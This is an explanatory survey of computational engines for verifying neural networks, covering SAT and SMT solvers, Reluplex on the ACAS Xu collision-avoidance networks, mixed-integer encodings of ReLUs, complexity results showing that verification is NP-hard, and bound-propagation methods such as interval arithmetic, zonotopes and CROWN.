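# Scalable computational engines for training, testing and verifying AI systems

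## Up to 2016: proof and test engines, and what learned systems changed

Formal verification means proving, mostly by machine, that a system behaves as its designers require. Chip makers use it routinely in design, and software engineers use it to find bugs and security holes. A computational engine is the algorithm and software that carries out a proof, searches for failures or generates data for testing and training. By 2016 the engines for chips and software had become very good, but they did not work for systems containing neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from code written by programmers.

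*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes verification as a problem with three inputs: a model of the system, S; a model of its environment, E; and the property the system should have, Φ. The engine returns yes if S satisfies Φ in E. If the answer is no, it normally supplies a counterexample, which is an allowed input or a run of the system that breaks the property. For a self-driving car, S would cover the sensors, software and brakes, E would cover the road and everyone else on it, and Φ might require the car to keep a minimum distance from every object. Φ has to be a specification, a precise statement of which outputs or behaviours count as correct for each input. A proof applies only to the system and environment as modelled, so if E leaves out cyclists, the proof doesn't show that the car will keep its distance from them.

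### Engines that worked on chips and software

A SAT solver is the simplest of these engines. Malik and Zhang (2009) explain in *Boolean Satisfiability from Theoretical Hardness to Practical Success* that it takes a formula of true-or-false variables joined by AND, OR and NOT, and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. SAT solvers suit digital circuits because the gates compute those same operations. To check that two signals in a circuit always agree, an engineer gives the solver a formula that is true when they differ. If no values satisfy it, the signals agree on every input. Most verification engines likewise search for a violation, and an exhaustive search that finds none proves that the property holds.

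A formula with n variables has 2^n possible assignments. Malik and Zhang wrote that formulas with a million variables were within reach of the solvers of 2009, although a solver could visit only about a billion points of the search tree in a day. This is possible because one choice often forces others. In one of their examples, four variables a, b, c and d must satisfy four clauses: (not a or not b), (not a or b or not c), (not a or c or not d), and (a or d). If the solver sets a to true, the first clause forces b to be false, the second then forces c to be false, and the third forces d to be false, so one decision finds a satisfying assignment among the 16 possible. When a run of choices ends in a contradiction, the solver works out which of them caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination for the rest of the search.

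Solvers improved quickly. On one set of hardware and software problems, a leading solver from 2000 took more than 500 times as long as the best solver of 2007. Malik and Zhang credit public benchmarks, regular competitions, and some structure in industrial problems that the solvers exploit but researchers could not fully explain. In the worst case, every known method still takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the formula.

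Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers add arithmetic and other kinds of reasoning to SAT solving. For example, if y1 and y2 are real numbers, a SAT solver treats the statements y1 < 0, y2 < 0 and y1 + y2 ≥ 1 as three unrelated variables that can all be true at once. An SMT solver pairs the SAT engine with an arithmetic solver, which rejects the combination because two negative numbers cannot add up to 1 or more. Software has many constraints of this kind, and SMT solvers were in early commercial use for software verification by 2009.

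Other properties concern behaviour over time, such as that every request eventually gets an acknowledgement, and model checkers handle these. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, in *Model Checking*, describe a model checker as an algorithm that determines whether an abstract model of a design satisfies a formula about its possible runs, and that returns an offending run if it does not. The obstacle is that the number of states multiplies with every component added to the design, which Clarke calls the state explosion problem in *Model Checking – My 27-year Quest to Overcome the State Explosion Problem*. Researchers eased it with binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which store large logical functions as compact graphs, and with SAT solvers, which can check every run up to some fixed number of steps.

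Simulation is the least demanding option. Engineers run the system on many inputs and check for violations of Φ, often using an algorithm to find inputs likely to cause them. This search for counterexamples is called falsification, and finding none does not prove that the system satisfies Φ. Seshia and colleagues still count it as formal verification when a formal specification guides the search, and they note its practical use on industrial automotive systems.

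Proof engines differ in whether they are sound and whether they are complete. A verifier is an engine that tries to prove that a network or system meets its specification for every allowed input. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always answers yes or no. A verifier that always answered "don't know" would be sound but not complete. Some SAT solvers give up completeness for speed. They start from random values and flip variables one at a time to satisfy more clauses. They can find a satisfying assignment, which in verification corresponds to a bug, but they can never show that none exists.

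### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies a non-linear function to the result. The most common such function in the networks discussed here is the ReLU, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. With ReLU, layer i computes the values V_i = ReLU(W_i V_(i−1) + B_i), where W_i holds the weights and B_i the constants. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. They are then fixed, so the trained network is as exactly defined as a circuit.

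Here is a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − x1

Let both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Each ReLU has two cases, depending on the sign of its input, so the two ReLUs together have four.

| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | f simplifies to |
|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | x1 |
| positive | negative | x2 |
| negative | positive | −x2 |
| negative | negative | −x1 |

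In every row the result is the largest of the four numbers x1, −x1, x2 and −x2. In the first row, for example, x1 exceeds both x2 and −x2. So f equals max(|x1|, |x2|), which is at most 1 on this square.

Suppose the specification is f ≤ 1.5, which is true by a comfortable margin. Testing cannot prove it, because the square contains infinitely many points. An SMT solver can prove it from the weights alone by searching for a point where f > 1.5, taking the four cases one at a time. Each case is linear, so standard methods for linear inequalities quickly show that no such point exists. The proof is sound and the method is complete.

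Both neurons here are unstable, meaning their inputs can be positive or negative within the square. With n unstable neurons there can be 2^n cases, or about a billion for thirty neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), a paper on an SMT solver for neural networks, reports that this worst case also occurs in practice, so plain case-splitting works only for very small networks. In the SAT example, one choice settled the other three variables, but here knowing that x1 + x2 is positive doesn't determine the sign of x1 − x2. When neurons mix many inputs, the sign of one often doesn't determine the sign of another, so the solver loses the forced deductions that made chip verification tractable.

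The same example illustrates local robustness, the property that a network's answer stays the same for all inputs within a given distance of one input. Suppose a device sounds an alarm whenever f exceeds 1.5. It is silent at (0, 0). The square consists of every point reachable from (0, 0) by changing each input by at most 1, so proving f ≤ 1.5 on the square proves that the device is locally robust at (0, 0). Researchers began studying this property because small changes to an image, some too slight for a person to notice, can make a trained classifier give the wrong label.

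### The first attempts

The survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) dates the field from *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), by Pulina and Tacchella of the University of Genoa. They trained a network to predict an industrial robot arm's final position along one axis from the angles of its six joints. The network had six inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. They trained it on 141 examples, all with positions between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, and asked whether its output could ever leave a given range.

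Their neurons used the logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve, in place of the ReLU. Exact reasoning about such curves is undecidable in general, so they covered the curve with a staircase of boxes of width p. The curve's slope never exceeds 1/4, so it rises by at most p/4 within one box, and boxes that allow for this rise are sure to contain it. The covering is a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that contains everything the network can do and perhaps more. The method is sound because if the relaxed network stays in range, so does the real one. If the relaxed network leaves the range, the slack in the boxes may be the cause, so the program tries the suspect input on the real network. If the real network stays in range on that input, the program makes the boxes narrower and starts again.

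The method proved, in about six seconds and eleven rounds, that the output stays within ±0.575 metres, a range 64% wider than the designers wanted. For a range of ±0.55 metres, it found a real counterexample. The network's typical error of 2.4 centimetres was good by ordinary standards, but average error did not reveal that for some joint angles the network predicted a position more than 20 centimetres outside the region it had learned from.

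In an early case of a proof engine supplying training data, Pulina and Tacchella also retrained the network on the false alarms. They labelled these suspect inputs with the network's own answers and added them to the training data, after which the program could prove a range of ±0.45. With correct labels from a simulator, adding two examples was enough to prove ±0.355. Networks retrained with random extra examples did worse in both rounds. Pulina and Tacchella had no theory to explain the improvement, and they noted that retraining sometimes lost a previously proved bound.

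Greater precision made the solver much slower. For one easy range, it took 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05, and 96,116 seconds (about 27 hours) with p = 0.005, on a network with three hidden neurons.

A 2016 blog post on decomposition.al, *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”*, noted how small the robot arm example was compared with a beginner's tutorial on recognising handwritten digits, which used 60,000 training examples with 784 inputs each. The post also questioned the need to verify that an output stays in range, since an engineer can simply clip it. This is a reasonable objection, but a 2011 follow-up by Pulina and Tacchella had moved to a different property, which they called local safety. On the blog's tentative reading, local safety requires inputs close to a training example to give outputs close to that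 example's output. This is a forerunner of local robustness, and clipping outputs to a range does not ensure it.

General-purpose SMT solvers fared no better when the two tried them on such networks. As late as 2017, Katz and colleagues described the existing dedicated tools as limited to very small networks, for instance one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Some researchers had handled larger networks by considering only input regions so small that no ReLU's input changes sign. The problem is then linear, but solving it verifies only an approximation of the property the user cares about.

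### The 2016 diagnosis and its 2022 revision

In July 2016, Seshia and colleagues at Berkeley set out five challenges for what they called verified AI. Two of these, generating training and test data and scaling verification, concerned engines. They wrote that the field would need "the analogs of SAT, BDDs, and SMT for AI-based systems". Their 2022 revision combined the two into a single challenge of scalable computational engines, with three gaps in designing data sets, answering quantitative questions and reasoning about a system part by part. They argued from the nature of the systems and took no measurements, but the record of the early tools is consistent with their argument.

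The gap in data arises because a training set has to meet requirements that a chip test does not. A chip test succeeds if a single input triggers a bug. The items in a training set must be legal and look realistic, and together they must follow a suitable distribution and vary enough for the network to generalise. The paper proposed randomised algorithms that generate examples under such constraints, and singled out a technique called control improvisation.

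Engineers often need a quantity rather than a yes or no, such as the probability of a failure or the distance by which a car clears an obstacle. If the model of traffic lets other cars do anything at all, an accident is always possible, and the engine keeps reporting counterexamples that no one can use. The model therefore needs probabilities for what other drivers do. The car itself is a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete switches, such as a brake controller changing mode. Even for linear hybrid systems, no algorithm can correctly determine in every case whether the system can reach a given state, so the problem is undecidable. Seshia and colleagues saw two options, either finding restricted classes of problems that are both realistic and tractable or accepting methods that are incomplete or unsound.

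Size is another difficulty. The 2022 text gives the example of an emergency braking system whose camera produces colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels. Each image has 1.8 million values with 256 levels each, so there are 256^1,800,000 possible images, a number with more than four million digits. The text's own networks for this task had up to 60 million parameters, compared with 25 in the robot-arm network of 2010.

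The difficulty of writing Φ is separate from the difficulty of checking it. The property f ≤ 1.5 is easy to state, so all the effort goes into the proof. But nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so for a module that has to tell pedestrians from other objects, there is no Φ to give the engine, however fast it is. Local robustness only partly avoids this problem, because it compares the network's output on an image with its outputs on similar images. A network that classifies a pedestrian as a lamp post passes if it does the same for every similar image.

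Seshia and colleagues suggested specifying the behaviour of the whole car, since a minimum distance is easy to state and does not mention pixels. The engine then has to reason about the camera, network, controller and traffic together over time, a far larger problem than the network alone. Software engineers usually handle this by splitting the system and giving each part a contract, which states what the part may assume about its inputs and must guarantee about its outputs. But the perception module has no contract, because the definition of a pedestrian is still missing. The 2022 revision proposes analysing the whole system first, inferring what the network must get right and in which situations, and focusing the engine there.

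## From 2017: exact solvers, and why the problem is hard

Splitting every ReLU into its two cases becomes impractical beyond a few dozen neurons. In 2017 Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, a solver that delays the splitting and often avoids it. They used it to prove properties of networks with 300 ReLUs, about ten times as many as earlier exact tools could handle. That year, other researchers got good results by rewriting the problem for general-purpose optimisation software. Neither approach is fast on every network, and complexity theory suggests that no exact method can be.

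### How Reluplex works

Reluplex extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex takes a set of linear equations, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable, and looks for values that satisfy them all. It starts from a guess that satisfies the equations but may leave some variables outside their limits. At each step it moves one such variable back within its limits and changes others so that the equations still hold. If this pushes another variable outside its limits, simplex corrects that one in a later step. If a variable is outside its limits and none of the variables tied to it can move in the direction needed to bring it back without leaving their own limits, the constraints have no solution.

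A ReLU is not linear, so simplex cannot handle it directly. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, b for its input and f for its output, which makes the connections between layers linear equations. It first satisfies the linear constraints without enforcing the remaining rule, f = max(0, b), and then repairs the ReLUs that violate it.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this on a network with one input x and two ReLUs, where b1 = x, b2 = −x and the output is y = f1 + f2. They ask whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x lies between 0 and 1.

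1. Set every variable to 0. The equations hold, but y is below its lower limit.
2. Raise y to 0.5. Because y = f1 + f2, raise f1 to 0.5 as well. All the linear constraints now hold.
3. Check the ReLUs. The first one is broken, because f1 is 0.5 while b1 is 0. Raise b1 to 0.5.
4. Because b1 = x, raise x to 0.5. Because b2 = −x, lower b2 to −0.5.
5. Check again. Both ReLUs now hold, since max(0, 0.5) = 0.5 and max(0, −0.5) = 0. The answer is yes, with x = 0.5.

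The solver found this without splitting any ReLU into cases. On larger networks, repairing one ReLU often breaks another, and the repairs could repeat forever. So when Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU five times, a threshold the team chose by trial, it splits the problem into two, one in which b is at least 0 and another in which b is at most 0. Splitting ensures that the method eventually reaches an answer, so it is complete.

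Reluplex keeps the number of splits down in two ways. It uses the equations to tighten the limits on each variable. If this shows that some b is at least 0.2, that ReLU can only be in its positive case and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. Reluplex also traces contradictions to the splits that caused them, as SAT solvers do. If it reaches a contradiction after eight splits and the fifth caused it, the solver abandons the last three together.

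The method is sound in theory, but the program used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed. It checked the accumulated rounding error at regular intervals, so a wrong answer was unlikely but still possible.

### The aircraft networks

The team tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its designers had stored the right advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained 45 networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

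Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties. Two of them state that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, in slightly different situations. Reluplex proved both on all 42 networks they covered, in about 11 minutes per network for one and 5 minutes for the other. For another property, about distant and much slower aircraft, Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours on 41 networks and ran out of time on four more. The longest proof took 50 hours and 548,496 splits for a single network. Reluplex never settled one property, which forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large.

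Reluplex also found counterexamples. One was an input on which a network disagreed with the original table, which confirmed a fault that simulations had suggested. The designers planned to retrain the network. The team had also required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and slow, and Reluplex found violations in 35 of 36 networks. This behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so the fault was in the property.

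General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, two SMT solvers solved none and two others solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three in about a second each and ran out of time whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

The size of the input region had a large effect on running time, since a wider region leaves more neurons unstable. At one of the five points where the team tested local robustness, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the advice stayed the same within a distance of 0.01, and about four hours for a distance of 0.1.

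ACAS Xu became a standard test for later tools. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), the results of a yearly contest between verifiers, reports that the original times ranged from seconds to days and that some runs never finished. The organisers allowed 116 seconds per property. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), typical times on these networks ranged from one second to about a minute.

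Reluplex grew into a tool called Marabou, which began as a fresh implementation of the same algorithm. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how it has changed since. By default, Marabou now adds up the violations of all the ReLUs and searches for values that bring the total to zero, instead of repairing ReLUs one at a time. When it has to split, it picks the ReLU with the most influence on that total. It also recomputes the limits on every neuron after each split, and can divide a problem among several processors. Marabou came second in the 2023 competition and first among the tools that ran without graphics processors.

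Users have also applied Marabou outside aviation. One group used it to check whether users of Decima, a network that schedules jobs on shared computers, could get a job scheduled earlier by misstating what the job needs. This was impossible for the vast majority of the job profiles the group examined but possible for some.

### One ReLU as a mixed-integer constraint

A mixed-integer program is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Companies use these programs for planning and scheduling, so the solvers have had decades of development. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) showed how much the way the ReLU is written affects the solvers' performance.

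Take y = max(0, z), where z lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The encoding adds a variable a that can only be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

In the small network f from the previous section, the input to the first ReLU was z = x1 + x2, with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1. So z lies between −2 and 2, and the last two constraints become y ≤ 2a and y ≤ z + 2(1 − a). Each value of a gives one of the two cases of the ReLU. If a = 1, the constraints become y ≤ 2 and y ≤ z. Since y ≥ z, y must equal z, and since y ≥ 0, z cannot be negative. If a = 0, they become y ≤ 0 and y ≤ z + 2. Since y ≥ 0, y must be 0, and since y ≥ z, z cannot be positive.

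Before trying both values of a, the solver lets a be any number between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an easy linear one. If this relaxation has no counterexample, no split is needed. The limits on z determine how much slack the relaxation has. At z = 0 the true output is 0. With limits of −2 and 2, the relaxed problem allows any y up to 1, because a = 0.5 gives y ≤ 1 in both constraints. With looser limits of −10 and 10, y can reach 5. This slack feeds into the next layer and grows there, so the solver finds false counterexamples and has to split to remove them.

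Tight limits can also remove a neuron from the search. If x1 lies between 0.6 and 1 and x2 between −0.4 and 0.4, then z lies between 0.2 and 1.4. Since z is always positive, the ReLU is stable, y = z, and the encoding needs no variable a.

Tjeng and colleagues therefore tightened the limits before starting the search. They computed rough limits by interval arithmetic, as in the sums above, and solved a linear program for a better limit only where the rough ones left a neuron unstable. On a classifier of handwritten digits, the procedure took 3.5 seconds per image on average. When they computed the limits for all valid images instead of each image's neighbourhood, it took 58 seconds per image, plus an hour of preparation. When they replaced l and u with a single symmetric limit, as several earlier encodings had done, it took 4,598 seconds.

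Running time followed the number of unstable neurons much more closely than network size. All four networks below classify digits, and the question was whether changing each pixel by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 can change the label.

| Training method | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs (mean) | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable bound on worst-case error | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Provable bound on worst-case error | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
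| Adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Another provable bound | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The middle two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their training. The smallest network took the longest, partly because the solver could not rule out any of the wrong labels in advance.

For the 4,804-ReLU network in the second row, Tjeng and colleagues settled every image in the test set, finding a counterexample for 4.38% and proving the rest robust. A strong falsification method had found counterexamples for only 4.11%. Their verifier was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex at finding the smallest change that alters a label. They also ran it on a network of 107,496 ReLUs for colour photographs, where only 0.31% of images reached the 20-minute limit. But this network mislabelled 73% of unaltered test images, so the experiment is more informative about the solver than about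 useful networks.

### Turning a logical formula into a network

Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that the verification problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes". A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. "Fast" here means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers believe no such method exists for NP-complete problems.

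The standard way to prove a problem NP-hard is to show that it can express 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three literals by OR, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) translates such a formula into a network with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause.

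Each logical variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A literal has the value v = x, or v = 1 − x if it is a negation. For a clause with literal values v1, v2 and v3 and average L, the network computes

(2/3)·[ReLU(v1 − 1/2) + ReLU(v2 − 1/2) + ReLU(v3 − 1/2)] − ReLU(L − 1/3)

and its output is the sum of these amounts over all the clauses. Suppose every input is exactly 0 or 1. Each true literal adds 1/3. If k literals in the clause are true, the last term subtracts (k − 1)/3 when k is at least 1, and nothing when k is 0. So a clause contributes 1/3 if it has any true literal, and 0 if it has none.

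The verifier must also consider inputs such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. Let d1, d2 and d3 be the distances from the clause's three inputs to the nearer of 0 and 1. A little algebra turns the clause's contribution into

min(L, 1/3) − (d1 + d2 + d3)/3

This is never more than 1/3. If a clause is false after every input is rounded to 0 or 1, each of its literals had a value equal to its distance d before rounding, so L = (d1 + d2 + d3)/3 and the clause contributed at most 0. Rounding therefore never lowers the output, and the network reaches its maximum at a true-or-false assignment. If there are m clauses and the best assignment leaves u of them false, the maximum is exactly (m − u)/3. Soltanalian checked this on 18 random formulas with a mixed-integer solver, which found the predicted maximum each time, to within numerical error.

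The property to verify is that the output never exceeds m/3 − 1/6. If the formula is satisfiable, the maximum output is m/3, so a counterexample exists. If not, the maximum is at most m/3 − 1/3, so the property holds. A verifier that always answered quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

The problem is also in NP if there is always a short proof that a counterexample exists. Katz and colleagues proposed using the counterexample itself, but they did not show that one can always be written with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, instead used a list of which case each ReLU is in, which leaves a linear problem that is easy to solve. They also found an error in the original translation from 3-SAT. The part of the network meant to force each input close to 0 or 1 also accepted every value in between. Their repair uses |x −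 1/2| − 1/2, which is zero only at 0 and 1. With these repairs, the original claim had a sound proof.

### Small, narrow and noisy networks

Verification remains NP-hard even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange showed this for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, and for deeper networks whose weights take only three values, one negative, one positive and zero. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) covers the case where no neuron applies a non-linear function. The problem then reduces to linear programming, which is easy.

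Restricting networks to narrow layers does not make the problem much easier either. In the 3-SAT translation above, the number of neurons in the layer grows with the formula. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, proved that the problem is NP-complete for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons per layer. They encode a whole assignment as one base-4 number, with 1 for true and 3 for false. The network processes the digits one at a time, and the gap between 1 and 3 lets a continuous function tell them apart. Another part of the network detects inputs that are not close to any valid code. The proof assumes that the network can be as deep as the formula requires. The problem is easy with one neuron per layer and open for two or three.

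Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, extended the result to smooth activation functions, for networks with six neurons per layer and with a small tolerance in the answer. They also proved that no algorithm can always decide whether a network with four neurons per layer reaches a given region when it feeds its output back into its input with no limit on the number of steps.

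Many controllers have few inputs, so researchers also hoped that running time would grow steeply with the number of inputs d but only mildly with the size of the network. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one, so an exact method can go through the regions one by one. With n neurons in each of h hidden layers, there are at most about n^(h·d) regions. For ACAS Xu, which has five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs, this limit is 50^30, or about 10^51. That is far below the 2^300 combinations of cases, but still far too many to go through.

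Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case. Even with one hidden layer, the exponent of n in the running time must grow in proportion to d. The proof relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held but unproved assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time, which is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP.

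Another possibility was that the hard networks were rare exceptions, with weights so finely balanced that any small disturbance would make them easy to verify. The simplex method takes exponential time on some carefully built problems, but researchers proved that small random changes to the numbers make it fast on average. Soltanalian tested the same idea for verification by adding random noise to every weight and constant of a network, with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005. The verifier is given the exact weights of the noisy network.

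The 3-SAT network described above would not work with this noise, because a single failed clause changes the maximum by only 1/3, while the total effect of the noise grows with the number of weights. Soltanalian therefore started from a stronger theorem, that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment fails at least a tenth of the clauses. The maxima for the two kinds of formula differ by at least m/30, so the gap also grows with the formula. With noise this small, the probability that the correct answer changes is at most e^(−m/8). Therefore, no sound and complete verifier can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly, which few researchers expect.

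Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, considered a different kind of weight uncertainty, in which the weights can lie anywhere within small ranges, as they might after a hardware fault. The verifier has to cover all the possible values. This makes the problem complete for a class that contains NP and is probably larger, even for networks without ReLUs, because unknown weights multiply unknown values and fixing the cases no longer makes the constraints linear.

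### Worst cases and trained networks

These theorems show that some networks are hard for any exact method, but not how common such networks are. The hard networks in the proofs come from logical formulas rather than from training on data. SAT is also NP-complete, yet chip makers rely on SAT solvers. Soltanalian states that the noise result does not predict running times on trained networks or rule out fast methods for networks with few unstable neurons.

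The problem is easier when few neurons are unstable. Sälzer and Lange showed that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. Only unstable ReLUs count toward that limit, because a stable ReLU behaves like a linear function. With ten unstable ReLUs, 1,024 linear programs are enough, however large the rest of the network is. In practice, solvers often do better than this bound. The 4,804-ReLU network that Tjeng and colleagues settled completely had 121 unstable neurons on average, and for at least half of the images the solver needed no splitting.

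Its counterpart, trained on adversarial examples, had 546 unstable neurons, and the solver failed to reach an answer within 20 minutes for 3% of the images. The way a network is trained therefore affects how hard it is to verify.

The theorems about running time also apply only to complete verifiers. A sound verifier that sometimes answers "don't know" can be fast on every network, for instance by computing an upper bound on the output and comparing it with the specification. But Froese and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to approximate a network's maximum output to within any constant factor. So unless P = NP, any fast method of this kind must give bounds that are far too high on some networks.

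## From 2018: fast bounds that may be too loose

A sound verifier can skip the exponential search by computing an upper bound on the output and returning "don't know" when the bound is too high. If the specification is f ≤ 1.5, a bound of 1.4 proves it, while a bound of 1.6 is inconclusive.

From 2018, several groups published verifiers of this kind for networks with thousands or tens of thousands of neurons. They all use bound propagation, which computes limits on each layer's values from the limits on other layers' values. They differ in how much information they keep about how the values depend on one another. Keeping more usually gives tighter limits but takes longer.

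### Intervals

The method that needs the least computation keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. In the small network from the first section, f = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − x1, both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 then lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2. The last term, −x1, is at most 1. Adding the three upper limits gives f ≤ 2 + 2 + 1 = 5.

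The true maximum is 1. The sum is too high because it combines values that never occur together. The first ReLU outputs 2 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1), while −x1 equals 1 only when x1 is −1. Interval arithmetic does not track that all three terms depend on the same x1.

The verifier stores each interval as a centre c and a half-width r. A layer with weights W and constants B turns these into a new centre, Wc + B, and a new half-width, |W|r, where |W| is W without its minus signs. Each calculation takes as much work as running the layer on one input, so the whole method takes about as much work as two forward passes, or ordinary runs of the network. This is fast enough that researchers also use interval bounds as a training loss.

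### Zonotopes

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) adapted abstract interpretation, an established technique for analysing programs by following sets of values instead of single ones. It represented these sets as zonotopes, which describe each value as a weighted sum of symbols ε1, ε2 and so on, each of which can be anything between −1 and 1. Two values that depend on the same input share a symbol, so zonotopes keep track of shared dependence.

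In the example, x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2, so the input to the first ReLU is exactly ε1 + ε2. The ReLU itself is not linear, so the verifier approximates it and adds a new symbol for the error. When the input z lies between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) always lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1. The two outputs h1 and h2 are therefore

h1 = (ε1 + ε2)/2 + 1/2 + ε3/2

h2 = (ε1 − ε2)/2 + 1/2 + ε4/2

and f = h1 + h2 − ε1 = 1 + (ε3 + ε4)/2. The inputs have cancelled out, and f lies between 0 and 2. This is much better than 5 but still too loose to prove f ≤ 1.5.

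This ReLU rule comes from DeepZ, which *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced as a successor to AI2, whose rule was looser and more generic. DeepZ also accounts for rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. On a digit classifier with 88,500 neurons, it proved local robustness for 97% of the images when each pixel could change by up to 0.1, taking 133 seconds per image on average.

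Each symbol has a coefficient for every neuron in a layer, and these coefficients are multiplied by the weights just as an input would be. Propagating a zonotope therefore takes about one forward pass per symbol. An image of 28 by 28 pixels starts with 784 symbols, and every unstable neuron adds another.

### The triangle, and linear bounds carried backwards

DeepZ's rule is not the tightest possible description of one ReLU. Consider an unstable ReLU with input z, output h, a lower limit l below 0 and an upper limit u above 0. Its graph runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). Any set of linear constraints that contains two points also contains the straight line between them, so every such relaxation must include the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). That line rises by u over a distance of u − l. The tightest constraints on this neuron alone are therefore

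h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These enclose a triangle. The slack is greatest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows any value from 0 to −ul/(u − l). The mixed-integer encoding in the previous section gives the same triangle when a can be any number between 0 and 1.

In the example l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper constraint is h ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the constraints for the two neurons gives

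h1 + h2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2

and so f ≤ 2, the same upper limit that the zonotope gave.

On a larger network, getting the best bound from the triangles means solving linear programs. Several groups avoided this in 2018 and 2019 by keeping just one straight line above each ReLU and one below it. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, called their version Fast-Lin. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, generalised it as CROWN, and Singh, Gehr and colleagues developed the closely related DeepPoly. To find an upper bound on an output, these methods work from the last layer back to the inputs:

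1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values.
2. Replace each ReLU that has a positive coefficient with its upper line, and each one that has a negative coefficient with its lower line.
3. Write each ReLU's input as a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and collect the terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain.

The result is a linear function A·x + c. If the inputs lie in a box with centre m and half-width r, the function's largest value is A·m + |A|·r + c, so the last step needs no solver. In the example, x1 and x2 cancel, leaving f ≤ 2.

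The slope of the lower line can be anything from 0 to 1. Fast-Lin makes the two lines parallel. CROWN chooses the slope separately for each neuron, normally 1 if u is larger than −l and 0 otherwise, which leaves the smallest area between the lines. Zhang and colleagues report that this raised the certified distance by up to 26%. But the best slope depends on the network. In the example, slopes of 0 or 1 for both neurons give only f ≥ −1, while a slope of 1/2 gives the exact bound, f ≥ 0. Later verifiers tune the slope. CROWN also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh and the logistic function.

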